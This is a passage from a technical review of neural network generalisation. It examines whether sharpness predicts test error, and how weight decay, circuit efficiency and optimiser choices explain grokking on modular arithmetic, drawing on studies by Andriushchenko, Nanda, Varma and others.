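A sharpness measure that is unaffected by rescaling may still be a poor predictor of test error. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the rank correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error in several collections of networks. This correlation is 1 if the sharper network in every pair has the higher error and −1 if it always has the lower error. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but its correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned with different random seeds, error on one set of deliberately misleading sentence pairs ranged from 45% to 95%, but its correlation with sharpness was at most 0.04.

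Flatter versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large collection of images and captions, made more errors on sketches and other unusual pictures. Andriushchenko and colleagues found this consistently when they compared 72 versions, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. The learning rate probably explains the result. Fine-tuning with larger steps led to flatter minima, but it also changed more of the useful features that CLIP had learned in pretraining.

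A more controlled experiment on CIFAR-10 had mixed results. Within groups of ResNet18 networks trained with the same data augmentation, the sharper ones had higher test errors. Across all the groups, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the measure of sharpness. For vision transformers it fell as low as −0.68.

Diagonal linear networks help explain why no single measure works everywhere. As in Wu and Su's stability conditions, average sharpness in these networks corresponds to the L1 norm of the coefficients, and worst-case sharpness to the largest coefficient. The L1 norm predicts test error well when the true coefficients are sparse, but the largest coefficient is more informative when they are similar in size. Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that the right definition of sharpness depends on the data.

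#### Flat networks that memorise

These correlations come from networks produced by ordinary training runs, few of which are likely to be the flattest possible. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) asked whether the flattest exact fits generalise. Each input was a list of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label was the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 examples using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. With batches of one example and small steps, SAM reduces the Hessian trace along the zero-loss set, much as label noise does.

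Wen and colleagues proved that in networks without bias terms (the constants that shift each unit's threshold), every flattest exact fit generalises if the number of training examples grows slightly faster than the input dimension. SAM found such a solution. With bias terms, some of the flattest exact fits only memorise the training set. The smallest possible trace of the Hessian of the squared error is 4√31, or about 22.3. A network that computes the product perfectly reaches this minimum, but so does one that outputs zero on every input outside the training set.

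The memorising network has one hidden unit for each training example, and each unit is active only in a tiny region around its example. This requires very large incoming weights. The trace depends only on the unit's outgoing weight and its output at the training example, so it doesn't measure the size of the incoming weights, whereas an L2 penalty increases with their squared size. Without a bias term, a ReLU unit is active for half of all input directions, so it can't isolate a single example in this way.

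In the experiment with bias terms, SAM reached a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but it generalised far worse. Wen and colleagues also tested a third architecture, with a simplified form of layer normalisation that rescales the hidden units' outputs to a fixed overall length. There, SAM found a network that generalised almost perfectly even though flat memorising solutions still existed, so something other than flatness must have led SAM to it.

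#### Flatness against small norm in high dimensions

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, found that flatness has a similar weakness when the data are noisy and the network need not fit them exactly. They compared two-layer ReLU networks that have small weights to those where gradient descent can settle, meaning that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most 2/η.

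Let a be the outgoing weight of a hidden unit multiplied by the norm of its incoming weights. An L2 penalty limits the sum of |a| over all units. Flatness limits a similar sum, but counts each unit according to how much of the data activates it. For inputs spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, a unit whose threshold lies at a distance t from the centre counts in proportion to (1 − t)^(d+2). With d = 10 and t = ½, it counts 1/4,096 as much as a unit whose threshold passes through the centre. Flatness therefore hardly restricts units that respond only near the edge of the ball, where most of the volume lies in high dimensions.

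Liang and colleagues proved that flat networks generalise, but that the number of examples they need can grow exponentially with the dimension. With n examples in d dimensions, the worst-case gap between training and test error falls no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)) for flat networks, compared with about n^(−1/4) for low-norm networks in any dimension. At these rates, halving the gap in 100 dimensions takes 16 times as many examples for a low-norm network and at least 10¹⁵ times as many for one that is only flat.

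They also trained networks with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions. With η = 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit ended up active on at most a tenth of the examples but kept large weights, and the mean squared error was about 1.105. With η = 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.1, all the units stayed active and the error was about 0.055. In one passage they call these training errors, but because the noise had a variance of 1, the errors are evidence of overfitting only if they measure the distance from the noiseless function. The runs also differed in learning rate, so they don't isolate the effect of weight decay.

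Even in smooth convex problems, flat minima can have a large error on new data while sharp minima generalise as well as possible. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) constructed such problems in *Flat Minima and Generalization*. A version of gradient descent designed to seek flat minima found them quickly in these problems but could still generalise badly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) could end at a sharp minimum that also generalised badly.

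#### Sharp networks that generalise

There is also evidence that good solutions can be sharp. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) describes synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat networks generalise perfectly, and relates their sharpness to the geometry of the boundary between classes. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different fractions of MNIST. A network trained on all 60,000 digits also fits any 1% of them, so it is a minimum of the loss on the smaller set too, but training on the smaller set never found such a network. When data were scarce, the minima that generalised well were sharper and occupied less of the parameter space than those that generalised poorly. Adding data made them relatively larger. A flat minimum may therefore be easy to find even when a sharper one generalises better.

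#### Evidence in favour of flatness

The most direct recent evidence that flatness matters comes from experiments that discourage it. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) added a term to the loss that rewarded sharpness, using the relative flatness measure. A ResNet trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached a validation accuracy of about 60%, compared with about 78% at best. When they removed the term after 200 epochs, accuracy returned to normal and the measured sharpness fell from about 2,210 to 1.9. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was about 38% with the term and 43% without it.

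Han and colleagues interpret this as evidence that relative flatness is necessary for good generalisation, at least when the learned features represent the data well and small changes to them don't alter the correct label. However, the sharpness term works only while the network's predictions are uncertain, and it conflicts with the ordinary loss, which pushes them towards certainty. Some of the lost accuracy may come from this conflict rather than from sharpness itself.

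*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* also reports that, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, its measure tracked generalisation across optimisers, batch sizes and learning rates, while ordinary sharpness did not. These are small image datasets, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found the weakest support for adaptive sharpness in transformers and fine-tuned models. Han and colleagues found that penalising flatness reliably delays generalisation, but encouraging flatter minima does not improve it much. They suggest that SGD already reaches minima that are flat enough.

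## Which circuits does weight decay prefer?

Weight decay favours circuits that produce large output scores from small weights. A circuit is an identifiable mechanism inside a network that computes all or part of the output. In small networks that learn arithmetic, the favoured circuit is usually one that generalises if there is enough training data, and one that memorises if there is too little. Several of the main experiments use the whole training set at every step, so they show the effect of weight decay without the noise of random batches.

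### Arithmetic that wraps around

In modular addition, sums wrap around. For example, 60 + 50 is 13 modulo 97. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 sums with this modulus, and researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an unrelated symbol, so the input doesn't show that 5 comes after 4, and the network has to learn this from the sums.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tables of this kind. In their best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. Training accuracy was close to 100% in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half hardly improved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. When networks learned to combine permutations of five objects from 25–30% of the table, removing one more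 percentage point of the table from the training set lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%.

On the permutation task, weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise within 100,000 steps, compared with most of the other changes that Power and colleagues tried. Decay towards the initial weights also helped, but less than decay towards zero, so they concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. Noise from random batches helped too. Grokking also occurred in the division run, which used no weight decay, so weight decay can't be its only cause.

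### A circuit that adds angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113, using AdamW on the full training set. It fitted the training sums early and generalised after around 10,000 epochs. By then, it represented numbers as positions on a circle:

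1. The input layer turns a into the angle 2πka/113, stored as a sine and a cosine, and does the same for b. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle.
2. The middle layers multiply these sines and cosines and combine the products using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for the sine. The result is the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. Angles wrap around by themselves, so this step needs no separate rule for sums above 112.
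3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise.
4. The output layer adds up these cosines for several frequencies to give the final score of c.

A single frequency hardly separates some wrong answers from the right one. With k = 14, a candidate that is too large by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

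A weighted sum of these cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

During training, the network first memorised the training sums. The generalising circuit then grew gradually while test accuracy was still low, and accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay removed the memorising weights. Vikrant Varma, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan that the jump comes late because the memorising circuit gives high scores to wrong answers on new inputs, and these outweigh the generalising circuit's scores for the correct answers until memorisation fades.

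### Efficiency: score for a given norm

Weight decay removes the memorising circuit and keeps the generalising one. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed that this happens because the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it needs a smaller parameter norm to produce a given score.

Suppose a network contains both circuits, and each classifies every training example correctly on its own. As with separable data, larger scores reduce the training loss further, but they require larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. Shifting norm from the inefficient circuit to the efficient one can therefore lower the total loss.

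Varma and colleagues made this precise in a simple model. The network's output is the generalising circuit multiplied by a weight w_G plus the memorising circuit multiplied by w_M. Both circuits give the same scores on the training data, and their norms at a weight of 1 are P_G and P_M. The model assumes that scores scale as in a homogeneous ReLU network with κ layers, so that a circuit with weight w has the norm w^(1/κ)P. This gives the objective

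L(w_G + w_M) + (λ/2)(w_G^(2/κ) P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) P_M²)

The training loss L depends only on the sum of the two weights, so the penalty alone determines how that sum is divided between the circuits. If κ is at least 2, the optimum has all the weight on the circuit with the smaller norm. If κ is below 2, doubling a circuit's score more than doubles its penalty, so the penalty is lower when both circuits keep some weight. Each weight is then proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), where P is the circuit's norm. For example, if κ = 1.2 and the memorising circuit has twice the norm of the generalising circuit, the generalising circuit contributes eight times as much to the score as the memorising one. The penalty strength λ affects the total score but not this ratio.

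According to Varma and colleagues, three ingredients are enough to produce grokking:

- The task has a circuit that generalises and another that fits the training data but fails on new inputs.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The generalising circuit takes longer to learn.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" reports a simulation that replaces circuits with two fixed lookup tables, one that memorises the training data and one that generalises. Each table's weight was a product of two factors, so it grew slowly if a factor started small. When the generalising table was more efficient than the memorising one and learned more slowly, test loss fell long after training loss. When the generalising table was less efficient, test loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss.

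The simulation builds in the slow learning without explaining it. In the interview with Filan, Varma suggested that a generalising circuit has several parts that are little use without one another, so each grows slowly until the others are in place. By contrast, a network can memorise examples one at a time, and each memorised example reduces the loss immediately.

### Why the amount of data matters

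Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. Adding an example can't make the most efficient network more efficient, because any network that fits the larger set also fits the smaller one. If the old network predicts the new example correctly, it can stay as it is. Otherwise it has to change, and the new fit will probably need a larger norm.

A generalising circuit gets new examples right, so its squared norm can stay the same as examples are added, whereas a memorising circuit gets nearly all of them wrong and its squared norm must keep growing to fit them. Suppose that memorising one sum adds 1 to the squared norm and that the angle-adding circuit has a squared norm of 1,000. Memorising then needs a smaller squared norm than the angle-adding circuit for 500 sums, but a larger one for 2,000.

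Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size. Weight decay should favour the generalising circuit on datasets larger than this and the memorising circuit on smaller ones. The critical size should not depend on λ, since λ multiplies both circuits' penalties by the same factor. If a task has few possible inputs, even the complete set may be too small to reach the crossover.

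### Testing the prediction

To test these predictions, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible sums, using AdamW and the full training set at each step. They first measured the efficiency of each circuit separately, using networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, for the memorising circuit and networks trained on large datasets for the generalising one. In the second group, they checked that the trigonometric pattern accounted for more than 95% of the size of the output.

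As predicted, memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce a given score as the dataset grew, while the norm that generalising networks needed did not depend on dataset size. However, the experiment used random labels as a stand-in for memorising true sums, and the two kinds of memorisation may require different norms.

The theory also implies that a network can lose its ability to generalise. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums until they got every sum right, then continued training on a small subset of them. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%, which they named ungrokking. The transition was sharp, and final accuracy was almost the same for every strength of weight decay. They found similar behaviour in other arithmetic and permutation tasks, and in most of these the transition point also did not depend on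 the strength of weight decay.

Ungrokking is strong evidence for the efficiency account because rival explanations don't predict it. One of them is that grokking is slow because the network has to find a good representation of the numbers. But a network that has already generalised has this representation, and training on fewer sums provides no new information that could replace it. The smaller training set instead changes the relative efficiency of the two circuits.

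Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end with a mixture. The team trained 200 networks, using ten random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six showed clear partial grokking, in which test accuracy rose late but only partway, for example to 83%. Others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. In one run with 1,532 sums, test accuracy rose to about 55%, stayed there for ten million epochs, and then reached 100% as the parameter norm suddenly dropped. The team suspects that such a network first finds an inefficient generalising circuit and later a more efficient one. The theory allows mixtures but does not require them, so these runs are weaker evidence for it than ungrokking is.

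### Where the efficiency account falls short

Efficiency varied considerably between random seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones. Varma and colleagues think that different seeds lead to different versions of the same algorithm, for example ones that use different frequencies. If so, training doesn't reliably find the most efficient version.

The critical dataset size also depends on the initial weights. One network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 sums to reach a test accuracy of around 70%. Networks that started from a perfect solution kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. In a related experiment on small datasets, networks that started from the generalising solution always reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. Training from random weights had therefore missed an efficient solution, so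 it does not always find the circuit that weight decay prefers.

Some of the model's assumptions are also doubtful. The team had expected the power law between norm and score to hold in real networks, but their measurements seemed to contradict it. The argument for a crossover still holds, because it depends only on larger scores requiring more norm, but the formula for how the circuits share the score is less well supported. The model also treats the circuits as independent, each with its own parameters, which Varma called "completely unrealistic" when he spoke to Filan. In real networks, memorising and generalising circuits share many of their large weights, far more than they would by chance.

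The theory also concerns an L2 penalty, whereas the experiments used AdamW, whose weight decay is not equivalent to one. The measurements show that the parameter norm predicts which circuit training with AdamW produces in this task, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Varma and colleagues regard their explanation's reliance on weight decay as its biggest limitation, since grokking can happen without weight decay. They speculate that the implicit regularisation of gradient descent favours the same circuits and adds to the effect of weight decay. Varma told Filan that SGD seems to favour circuits similar to those an L2 penalty favours, but probably with some interesting difference.

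It is also uncertain how far the account extends beyond arithmetic. A sharp transition requires two distinct groups of circuits with none in between. A language model needs many circuits for spelling, grammar and other skills, and these probably differ widely in efficiency and in how fast they develop.

### What sets the length of the delay

Efficiency predicts which solution training should reach, but not how long it takes to get there. Lyu and colleagues predict that a homogeneous network with large starting weights of scale α and weight decay λ leaves the kernel regime at a time of about (1/λ) log α. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the sums modulo 97, using full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.002 and λ = 0.0001. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped to 100% after about ten times as many.

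At these settings, a time of 1/λ corresponds to 5 million steps, so the observed delay has the expected order of magnitude. Larger starting weights and weaker decay both delayed the jump. According to the formula, starting weights 100 times as large would add about 23 million steps. Stronger decay made the jump happen earlier, but decay above a small threshold made training accuracy collapse.

One popular explanation of the delay is that a network generalises once its weight norm has shrunk into a favourable range. Lyu and colleagues object that a homogeneous network can represent the same classifier at any norm. In their theory, the norm matters because large weights keep the network in the kernel regime, where it uses its random initial features.

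#### A formula based on the norm gap

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, start from the norm at the moment of memorisation instead of the initial norm. Because weight decay shrinks the weights exponentially, the time it takes to bring the norm from one value to another grows with the logarithm of their ratio. Their formula for the delay is proportional to

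(1/ηλ) log(‖θ_mem‖²/‖θ_post‖²)

where θ_mem are the weights at memorisation and θ_post those after generalisation. For AdamW, they replace ηλ with a measured rate of shrinkage.

The formula was tested in 293 runs, most of them on modular addition. The delay was close to inversely proportional to both the weight decay and the learning rate. In ten runs modulo 97 with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the average delay was 1,000 steps, and the formula gave 1,251. A version of the formula that uses only information available at memorisation predicted the delay with an average error of 35%.

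With ηλ = 0.1%, weight decay alone shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, which reduces the squared norm by about 0.2%. The squared norm in these runs approached its final level more slowly, at about 0.14% per step, which suggests that the gradient of the training loss partly counteracted the decay. Truong and colleagues compare the 0.14% with ηλ itself and conclude that AdamW speeds up the shrinkage.

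Truong and colleagues also argue that generalisation can lag behind memorisation only if the memorising solution has a larger norm than the generalising one. In 15 runs on sparse parity, where the label depends on only a few of the input bits, the norm was higher at the end than at memorisation, and the networks generalised without delay. But the proof assumes that every network with a norm above that of the generalising solution predicts worse. This can't hold for homogeneous networks, because scaling up a perfect classifier's weights increases the norm without changing the predicted classes. The theorem also covers only training with weight decay.

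#### The same λ under SGD

SGD never even memorised the training data with the settings at which AdamW reliably grokked. The network's squared weight norm shrank steadily to about 0.00003. Truong and colleagues explain that weight decay overwhelmed the gradient from the start under SGD, whereas AdamW can still learn because it rescales each weight's gradient.

For SGD, λ = 1 amounts to a penalty of ½‖θ‖², which a rough calculation shows is severe. A network with all weights at zero gives each of the 97 answers the same probability, so its loss is log 97, or about 4.6. Any network with a squared norm above 9.2 has a larger total loss than the zero network, even if it fits the data perfectly. The AdamW networks had squared norms in the thousands when they memorised.

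Truong and colleagues conclude that grokking requires an optimiser that can separate memorisation from shrinkage, as AdamW does. But in an experiment by Lyu and colleagues, plain gradient descent grokked modular addition with λ = 0.0001, which contradicts this conclusion. The same λ has a different effect under SGD than under AdamW, so SGD's failure at λ = 1 doesn't show that it prefers other circuits.

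#### Short pulses of weight decay

Shrinkage of the total norm doesn't explain every delay. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) briefly raised or lowered weight decay at different moments between memorisation and generalisation, then restored it and continued training. They did this about 239,000 times in 70 runs on three tasks. Early changes shifted the time of generalisation with no consistent relation to their size. With later changes, made while test accuracy was still at chance, larger increases led to earlier generalisation and larger decreases to later generalisation.

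In Lin and Wang's main task, deciding whether two numbers are both odd or both even, or one of each, the total norm stayed within about 4% of its initial value on the plateau. Weight decay clearly affected how long the plateau lasted, but the network did not need its total norm to fall before leaving it. Norm may have moved from one circuit to another while the total hardly changed. The efficiency account would allow this, but Lin and Wang did not measure it.

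They also compared the networks that the pulses produced with the one from the undisturbed run. After early pulses, a barrier of high test loss often separated the two solutions, but after late pulses it nearly vanished. Late in the plateau, then, weight decay mostly affected how soon a network generalised and had little influence on which solution it reached.

### Looking up an answer or remembering it

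Weight decay can also affect whether a transformer learns from examples in its input (in-context learning). Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, set up a task that a network could solve in two ways. Each training sequence contained eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth picture to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels in its weights.

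To tell the strategies apart, Singh and colleagues tested the network on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying works, and on sequences without a matching character, where only memory works. Without regularisation, the network first learned to copy. Over tens of millions of steps, memory replaced copying while the training loss continued to fall. This is the reverse of grokking, because the more general strategy came first and then disappeared.

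An L2 penalty preserved in-context learning. With stronger penalties, the copying ability faded more slowly, until it did not fade at all during the experiment and memorisation declined instead. Singh and colleagues inferred that the copying circuit has the smaller norm. Varma and colleagues suggested that this is another case of circuit efficiency, since copying works for any number of characters while memorisation requires storing each one. Above a penalty strength of 0.0001, however, in-context learning became temporary again.

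The inference about norm is indirect, because Singh and colleagues did not measure the weight norm each circuit needs. They also found that applying weight decay only to the attention layers, which let the network compare pictures, did not preserve in-context learning. Applying it to the image encoder or to the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located stored facts, did help. Weight decay may therefore have preserved copying by making memorisation harder, regardless of which circuit had the smaller total norm.

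*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) shows in a minimal model that penalising the attention part can have the opposite effect. Without regularisation, the attention parameter that supports in-context learning keeps growing, though more and more slowly, and the ability persists. With an L2 penalty on this parameter alone, in-context learning can fade once the network has memorised the data so well that the remaining training loss is too small to maintain the parameter against the penalty. Which circuit weight decay preserves therefore depends on which weights it shrinks as well as on the total norm each circuit needs.

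## Do networks find the same circuits without weight decay?

Small networks can learn modular addition without weight decay, and in the simplest architecture they seem to learn nearly the same trigonometric features as networks trained with it. Whether they do so for the same reason is less clear. Varma and colleagues conjecture that the implicit regularisation of gradient descent also favours the generalising circuit, and that its effect adds to that of weight decay. If so, networks should generalise without weight decay, they should do so because gradient descent favours efficient circuits, and their circuits should match those learned with weight decay. There is plenty of evidence on whether networks generalise without weight decay, much less on why, and very little on whether the circuits match.

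### Generalisation without weight decay

Power and colleagues compared training methods on the task of combining permutations of five objects, training for up to 100,000 steps. Every method fitted the training data within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, but the methods needed different fractions of the table of combinations to generalise. Most variants used Adam without weight decay, including runs with random batches, with the whole training set at each step, with dropout, and with noise added to the weights or the updates. Even full-batch Adam with no added noise generalised to some extent when the training set covered a large part of the table. Generalisation also required a learning rate within a range of about a factor of ten.

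The best-known run in the original experiments, on division, was trained without weight decay, a deliberate choice to show how late generalisation can begin. Later papers sometimes overlook this. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), for example, states that weight decay was essential in those experiments.

Adam isn't necessary either. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a network with one hidden layer on 49% of the sums modulo 97. He used full-batch gradient descent, squared loss and no regularisation, and the network still generalised, though long after it had memorised the training sums. Weight decay, momentum and adaptive optimisers such as AdamW generally helped it generalise sooner and from less data.

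Dmitry Vaintrob calls the supposed need for explicit regularisation a "persistent myth" in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a conversation with Kaarel Hänni. In Vaintrob's experiments with Nina Rimsky, well-designed networks often learned modular addition immediately without regularisation. Regularisation improved the results in some architectures and worsened them in others that had some layers frozen. The optimiser mattered more. Adam did much better than SGD, and a large learning rate did better than a small one even when the small one had proportionally more epochs.

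Part of this disagreement is about what "grokking" means. Vaintrob uses the word for any sudden generalisation, which in most of his networks came long before training accuracy reached 50%. His results show that networks can learn the task without weight decay, but not that a network that has already memorised its data will later generalise without it. Vaintrob also attributes the myth that grokking requires weight decay to a recent DeepMind paper, apparently the one by Varma and colleagues, but that paper acknowledges that grokking occurs without it.

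Quintin Pope set out to prevent generalisation on modular arithmetic. He removed weight decay, used the full training set at each step with a low learning rate, and calculated the loss with 64-bit precision. The network didn't generalise. Eric Michaud pointed out that generalisation without explicit regularisation might take between one and ten million steps, so Pope's run of 30,000 may have been too short. Pope replied with further runs. With a batch size of 50, the network generalised within 30,000 steps. A learning rate of 0.07 was also enough, though training was less stable. Noise and large steps can therefore partly substitute for weight decay, at least by making generalisation faster.

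The strongest opposing evidence is in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* by DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), whose unregularised networks never generalised. They measured each network's complexity by simplifying its weights as far as possible without changing the loss by more than a fixed amount, then compressing the result. The compressed size rose while the networks memorised. It fell again as the regularised networks generalised, but stayed high in the unregularised ones.

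"Never" here can only mean "not within the length of the runs". Power and colleagues' network took nearly a million steps to generalise on division, and smaller training sets can lengthen the delay considerably. Batch size, learning rate, optimiser, architecture and the size of the starting weights can also determine whether a network generalises before a run ends. Since Gromov's network generalised without regularisation, the results of DeMoss and colleagues probably reflect such differences in set-up and can't establish a general rule.

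### Is a preference for efficient circuits the cause?

Varma and colleagues suggest that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of the explicit and implicit effects. For example, suppose the implicit effect acts like extra weight decay of strength ε, so that the delay is proportional to 1/(λ + ε), where λ is the explicit weight decay. If generalisation takes 10,000 steps at λ = 1 and a million without weight decay, ε is about 0.01. Adding the two effects would explain why the delay grows as weight decay gets weaker but remains finite without it.

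The margin theorems give some reason to expect such an effect, because an efficient circuit has a large normalised margin. However, they guarantee only a slow approach to a stationary point. They also don't apply to squared loss, so they can't explain why Gromov's network generalised. Several other explanations don't require a preference for efficiency, although some overlap with it.

#### Small starting weights

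*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2023) attributes grokking to how training and test loss depend on the weight norm. Plotted against the norm, training loss is typically L-shaped, because a network with any sufficiently large norm can fit the data. Test loss is U-shaped, and low only in a middle range. A network with large starting weights can therefore memorise quickly, but it generalises only when its norm has shrunk into that range. A network that starts within the range doesn't need weight decay to reach it.

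Michaud says they tested this by multiplying standard starting weights by a constant and then keeping the norm fixed throughout training. With a large constant, the network often fitted the training data without generalising, but a suitable constant let it generalise and, on modular addition, almost eliminated the delay between fitting and generalising. Vaintrob likewise thinks that small starting weights can replace explicit regularisation, because training then starts closer to solutions with a small norm and reaches them in fewer steps.

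#### Late feature learning

Kumar and others argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2024) that networks generalise late when they leave the kernel regime late. They trained a two-layer network on a polynomial regression problem using plain gradient descent without regularisation. The network first fitted the training data using its random initial features, which suited the problem poorly. It generalised once training had changed those features. Scaling the network's output let them control how fast the features changed, and therefore how long generalisation was delayed.

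*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) considers this transition the most promising explanation of grokking, whether explicit or implicit regularisation triggers it. Lyu and colleagues had shown that weight decay can push a network out of the kernel regime. Kumar argues that the training loss remaining after memorisation can be enough to do this. Similarly, Gning and Dohmatob's network learns a weak feature late because memorisation leaves some training error. Neither case requires a bias towards small weights.

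#### Loss spikes

Adam can also disturb a network that has memorised its data. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak and colleagues (2022) found that very late in training, adaptive optimisers alternate between stable and unstable phases, visible as cycles in the norm of the last layer's weights. The gradients are tiny after memorisation, but Adam can still take large steps because it divides them by a measure of their size, plus a small constant. The training loss then spikes, and the network tends to generalise afterwards.

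According to Gromov's summary, Thilak and colleagues argue that with Adam and no regularisation, grokking requires these spikes. They could turn both the spikes and grokking on or off by changing the small constant. Spikes can't explain grokking in every network, because the training loss fell almost steadily in Gromov's own runs with plain gradient descent, and Varma and colleagues saw no spikes in most of their experiments. Vaintrob still favours this mechanism to explain why the learning rate and Adam mattered so much in his networks.

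#### Rounding errors

Weight decay may help by removing an obstacle to learning rather than by favouring one circuit. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto and others attribute this obstacle to the softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Once a network has memorised its data, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up all its scores, without changing any prediction. When the right answer's score is about 17 higher than every other score, the other exponentials are too small to affect the sum in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed probability of the right answer is then exactly 1, and the loss is exactly 0. The gradient on the right answer's score becomes zero, so learning can stop before the network finds a solution that generalises.

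Weight decay prevents this by limiting the scores. Prieto and others got networks to generalise without it, either by replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly or by removing from each update the component that only scales the existing weights. If rounding is the obstacle, training may not favour memorisation even when a network fails to generalise without weight decay.

This mechanism can't explain every slow run. In 64-bit arithmetic, the scores can differ by about 37 points before the same rounding occurs, yet Pope's full-batch network with 64-bit loss calculations didn't generalise within 30,000 steps. Squared loss has no softmax, which may be one reason Gromov's network could generalise without weight decay.

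#### Circuits that serve many examples

Pope argues that SGD favours general circuits because more examples reinforce them. A circuit that adds correctly receives a useful gradient from every sum in the training set, while a circuit that memorises a single sum receives one only from that sum. Memorising circuits are easier to form, but in this account SGD gradually combines them into more general ones. Batch noise and weight decay help by breaking up the memorising circuits.

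Rohin Shah, a co-author of Varma's, thought it more likely that the network finds a complete general circuit and then takes a long time to strengthen it, because memorisation has left only tiny gradients. If so, a higher learning rate after memorisation should make the network generalise sooner. Pope tested this by raising the learning rate after 1,000 steps. With a fiftyfold increase the network did generalise sooner, but with a tenfold increase it failed to generalise fully, and in both cases training accuracy fell sharply at first. Shah accepted that this counted against his account. The result isn't strong support for Pope's account either, since raising the learning rate seemed to change the whole course of training.

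Pope's argument also overlaps with the efficiency account. As Hänni explains in his conversation with Vaintrob, a generalising circuit needs less norm because it uses the same weights to raise the right answer's score on many examples, while a memorising network needs separate weights for each one. Sharing weights could therefore produce both larger gradients and a smaller L2 penalty.

### Grokking with other penalties

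Penalties other than weight decay can also produce grokking. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) studied training on g + βh, where g is the training loss, h is a penalty and β is its strength. They proved that if the loss falls quickly enough near the starting weights and β is small, training has the same two phases as with a small L2 penalty. Once the weights fit the data, h approaches its lowest possible value among exact fits within a number of steps proportional to 1/(αβ), where α is the learning rate. This produces grokking if the solutions with the lowest penalty generalise.

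One of their examples has 30 measurements and 100 unknown coefficients, only five of which are non-zero. With an L1 penalty of strength 0.00001 and a learning rate of 0.1, 1/(αβ) is a million steps. The training error fell to about 10⁻⁶ long before the error in the coefficients fell. Weaker penalties took longer but recovered the coefficients more accurately.

An L2 penalty can't solve this problem in a shallow linear model, because the ridge solution misses any part of the true coefficients outside the span of the 30 measurements. For random Gaussian measurements, that part would average about 70% of the coefficients' squared norm. When Notsawo and colleagues used large starting weights and a small L2 penalty, the test error still dropped abruptly late in training. The penalty had removed what was left of the starting weights, but the model had not recovered the true coefficients. They call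 this "grokking without understanding", a phrase from earlier work on linear models. A sudden drop in test error therefore doesn't prove that a network has found the right solution.

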